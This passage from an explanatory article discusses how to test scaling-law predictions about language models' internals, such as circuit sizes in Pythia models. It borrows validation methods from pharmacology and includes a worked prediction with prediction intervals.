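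If this explanation is right, a very long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The sparse model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability, although nobody had traced their circuits for the task. The shared error is better evidence that the models count brackets in the same way than a similar number of heads or edges would be, but it isn't proof, because models with different mechanisms can share a weakness. Researchers could run the same test on much larger models without looking inside them.

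## How should a scaling claim about a model's internals be tested?

A claim that some internal quantity follows a power law in model size is useful only if it predicts that quantity in models nobody has measured. Pharmacologists have checked predictions of this kind for decades, and researchers can borrow from them to the extent that the two problems are similar.

### How closely do the two problems match?

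| Pharmacology | Neural networks | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Body weight | Model size | Partly. An animal has one weight, but a model has several sizes that can disagree. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but a third as many heads. |
| Species | Model family | Loosely. A species gives one point on the line and a family gives several, so a family is more like a group of related species, such as rodents. |
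| Maturation | Training | Well. Both can change the measured quantity while size stays the same. Developers can also save copies of a model during training, which makes it easier to separate the two effects. |
| Elimination pathway | Mechanism | Well. A line fitted to small cases is only a safe guide if the large case works in the same way. |

The quantities differ more than the table shows. Researchers can measure clearance without fitting an allometric line, and two laboratories using different chemical assays should get about the same value. But a feature count depends on the dictionary, and a circuit's size depends on the search method. When Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced ACDC with a gradient-based search, the resulting circuits recovered only 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in the Pythia models above 160 million parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC circuits of the same size.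 The gradient method would presumably need many more edges to do as well, so a scaling law for circuit size describes both the model and the search method.

Developers also choose a network's width and depth, which makes "size" ambiguous. In Katta's example, two models with equal numbers of parameters differ twofold in their number of neurons. But researchers could use this freedom to train one series of models that differ only in width and another that differ only in depth. Pharmacologists can't vary an animal's proportions this way.

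Pharmacologists extrapolate because an untested dose could hurt people. Measuring a large model poses no such danger, but access and cost are obstacles. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours to extract 75 circuits from models with at most 1.4 billion parameters. A developer who can afford to measure a large model directly should do so, and even one measurement tests the scaling line.

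Pharmacologists also have a track record, because they always predict clearance for the same species and can score a method on hundreds of drugs that people have already taken. Interpretability researchers have measured few tasks, and their target changes whenever someone releases a larger model. They could build a similar record by predicting circuit sizes for many tasks in one large model and reporting how many predictions were within twofold of the measured size.

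### A test procedure

Because a high R² says little about extrapolation, Mallillin and colleagues recommend other checks: prediction intervals, refitting without each species, limits on what is biologically plausible, and criteria that penalise extra fitted constants. In the study of neural networks, goodness of fit is still a common check, according to *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025), a survey of over 50 papers. Pharmacology's checks could be adapted for a model's internals as follows:

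1. Fix the measurement and its cutoff before examining the largest model. For a circuit, this means choosing the task, the search method, the type of ablation, and how accurate the circuit has to be.
2. Compare several size variables, such as parameters, neurons and heads, and choose one using only the small models.
3. Fit the law to the small models only, and check at several stages of training that the trend doesn't come from some models being less fully trained.
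4. State a 95% prediction interval for the large model. A confidence interval for the line is too narrow, because it leaves out the new model's own deviation. In the four-species example, it ran from 13 to 905 mL/min, compared with 6 to 1,970 for the prediction interval.
5. Hold out the largest model until the prediction is final, then measure it and publish the error.
6. Leave out one model family at a time and predict it from the others. If this fails, the law may hold only within families.
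7. Compare rival curves, including a constant, a power law with a floor, and a curve with a bend.
8. Check by ablation that the large model uses the same mechanism as the small ones.

Using more small models narrows the prediction interval considerably. Going from four models to ten lowers the interval's multiplier t from 4.30 to 2.31, and small models take little compute to train. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026), one training run at 1 billion parameters uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million, if the amount of data grows in proportion to model size.

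More models also help with the seventh step. The Akaike information criterion, a common way to compare curves, rewards a close fit and penalizes each fitted constant. With four models, its small-sample version is undefined even for a straight line, because the correction divides by zero. The rival curves then have to be compared by how well they predict the held-out model.

Ablating the copying circuits in the Pythia study cut accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to at most 0.44% for the other six. These results show that the models need those edges, but a model that copied by some other mechanism would presumably also fail if its circuit were removed. Predicting a particular failure would be more informative. If a large model uses the same two-step copying mechanism, ablating its previous-token heads should stop its induction heads from attending to the right position.

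Ablating a head can also have no effect even when the head matters, because other heads sometimes compensate for it. The result can also depend on the type of ablation. Edges that ACDC had selected only for rare tokens, or only for common ones, helped slightly more with those tokens than with others when the team replaced the remaining signals with ones from corrupted prompts. The edges showed no clear advantage when the team used zeros or average values instead.

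### Predicting the circuit in Pythia-1.4B

The published edge shares are enough to try part of this procedure. The task is to predict what share of its edges Pythia-1.4B uses for copying, given only the four smaller models. With the number of parameters as the size variable, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The least-squares line is log₁₀(share) = 2.310 − 0.523 × log₁₀(N), where the share is a percentage and N is in millions.
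2. At N = 1,400, the line gives a share of 4.6%.
3. The typical miss is 0.286 log units, or a factor of 1.9. With two degrees of freedom, t is again 4.30.
4. The square root in the interval formula is 1.40. Multiplying the three numbers gives 1.72 log units, or a factor of about 53 in each direction.

The table shows the same calculation with other size variables and without Pythia-1B, the model farthest from the trend with parameter count. The actual share in Pythia-1.4B was 2.8%.

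| Size variable | Smaller models used | Degrees of freedom | Predicted share | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | All four | 2 | 4.6% | 0.09% to 242% |
| Parameters | Without Pythia-1B | 1 | 1.1% | 0.9% to 1.4% |
| Heads | All four | 2 | 4.2% | 1.2% to 15% |
| Heads | Without Pythia-1B | 1 | 4.6% | 1.0% to 21% |
| Total edges | All four | 2 | 4.3% | 1.4% to 13% |
| Total edges | Without Pythia-1B | 1 | 4.6% | 1.1% to 19% |

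The fit to parameter count across all four models is useless for prediction, because its interval covers almost every share of a model's edges that a circuit could contain, as well as impossible shares such as 242%.

Without Pythia-1B, the three remaining points fit a line with an R² above 0.9999, and the interval is narrow even though the critical value of t rises to 12.7. But the actual share is 2.5 times the predicted one and twice the top of the interval. The points lie within 1% of the line, and rounding alone could have moved the published 4.4% for Pythia-410M by about that much, so the close fit must be partly luck. The interval would miss one time in 20 even if the model behind it were right, but a likelier explanation is that the share doesn't depend on parameters alone. Pythia-1B was the only one of the four models that could have revealed this, so discarding it as an outlier would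 have led to false confidence in the prediction.

Predictions from heads or total edges hardly change when Pythia-1B is left out. They are too high by a factor of about 1.5, but the actual share falls well inside every interval. However, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B have the same number of heads and edges, so these predictions don't extrapolate in the chosen size variable. Reusing Pythia-410M's share of 4.4% would have worked about as well.

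This trial also breaks two of the rules above. The case for using heads or edges came from a comparison that included Pythia-1.4B, and the cutoff differed between models. With Pythia-410M's lower cutoff, the share in Pythia-1.4B might have been two to three times as high, and the predictions would have been too low instead of too high. Extracting 15 circuits from each model makes each model's average more precise, but the line still has only four points.

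In these Pythia models, the circuit's share of edges falls as the number of heads rises. Across the four smaller models, the exponent is −0.93, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.56 to −0.29. The interval excludes 0, the exponent for a constant share, but includes the exponent of about −1 that a constant number of circuit edges per head would give. The result doesn't show whether the same pattern holds for other model families or tasks.

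Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, would provide a real test. A line through all five models predicts a share of 1.3%, with an interval of 0.4% to 4.3%. The test would take a lot of computation because ACDC checks edges one at a time. Pythia-6.9B should have about seven times as many edges as Pythia-1.4B and five times as many parameters, so the search would take roughly 35 times as much computation.

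### Loss is easier to extrapolate than task performance

The best precedent for extrapolating to a much larger model is predicting its loss. Katta cites OpenAI's 2023 report that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss early in training. But even loss predictions need more care than a smooth published curve suggests.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted loss curves to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the curves' predictions at 268 million. The accuracy of the predictions depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings, such as the learning rate. With 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they couldn't see a reliable law. With 64 the law was visible but extrapolated poorly, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were the hardest to tune. Only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1%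 at 134 million.

Internal measurements on small models could be irregular for the same reason. Bayat Makou and colleagues examined one trained model of each size, so their data can't show how much circuit sizes would vary with different training settings.

Extrapolating the loss much further than eightfold in model size was unreliable even after thorough tuning. Separate sets of 128 runs gave curves that agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mainly because the losses of small models give little information about the floor, the loss that the curve approaches as models grow. Suppose two curves pass through a loss of 4 at 4 million parameters and 3 at 34 million, but one has a floor of 1 and the other a floor of 2. They differ by about 1% between those sizes, 7% at 268 million parameters, and 44% at 100 billion.

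The floor can determine which of two designs looks better. The same study compared two places to put the layers that rescale a network's activations. The fitted curves implied that the older design would eventually perform better if each design had its own floor, but that the newer one would remain better if both had the same floor. The team preferred the newer design, partly because it did better near the data, where the curves are most reliable.

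Performance on particular tasks is harder to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as the loss fell. On the others, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, or was too noisy to extrapolate.

Details of the experimental setup could also change the pattern. On a test of common-sense questions, performance rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, which used a different number of answer choices. A reading test showed no trend in one study because the models' losses covered too narrow a range. On a third test, changing the text used to measure loss changed which of two training datasets looked better.

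The 39% comes from one collection of tasks and models, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that better methods might make more tasks predictable. The 2026 study, which shares two authors with it, doesn't dispute the figure but avoids the problem by comparing models trained on the same data, because earlier work found that such models have about the same abilities at the same loss. This comparison helps a developer choose between two designs, but it doesn't show what a model with a much lower loss will be able to do.

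Loss can fall smoothly as models grow even if individual skills appear abruptly. Suppose models acquire each of 1,000 skills suddenly, at sizes spread evenly on a log scale between 10 million and 100 billion parameters. Every tenfold increase in size then adds 250 skills, so average performance across the skills rises in a straight line on that scale. But testing small models doesn't reveal the size at which any particular skill will appear.

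### Which of the two does an interpretability measure resemble?

Some internal measures resemble the loss because they average or count over many units. Examples are the number of Rosetta neurons, for which Dravid and colleagues found similar exponents in several pairs of model families, and a dictionary's reconstruction error, which has the same problem with its floor as the loss. We expect measures like these to extrapolate best, although training doesn't directly reward a model for having Rosetta neurons, and their number didn't follow the scaling law in one family of image models.

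Circuit size is more like task performance. It concerns one skill and depends on a cutoff and on the wording of the prompts. The ablation counts for factual recall in Pythia were similarly irregular, with different trends on different sets of questions.

Averaging is no guarantee of success, though. Steerling-8B's independence loss is an average too, and the curves fitted to small models predicted it poorly.

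Even a law that reliably predicts an average may not show whether a large model has a particular feature or circuit. The Rosetta-neuron law might predict how many shared neurons a larger model has, but not whether one of them responds to JavaScript. Researchers will usually have to look for a specific feature or circuit in the model itself.
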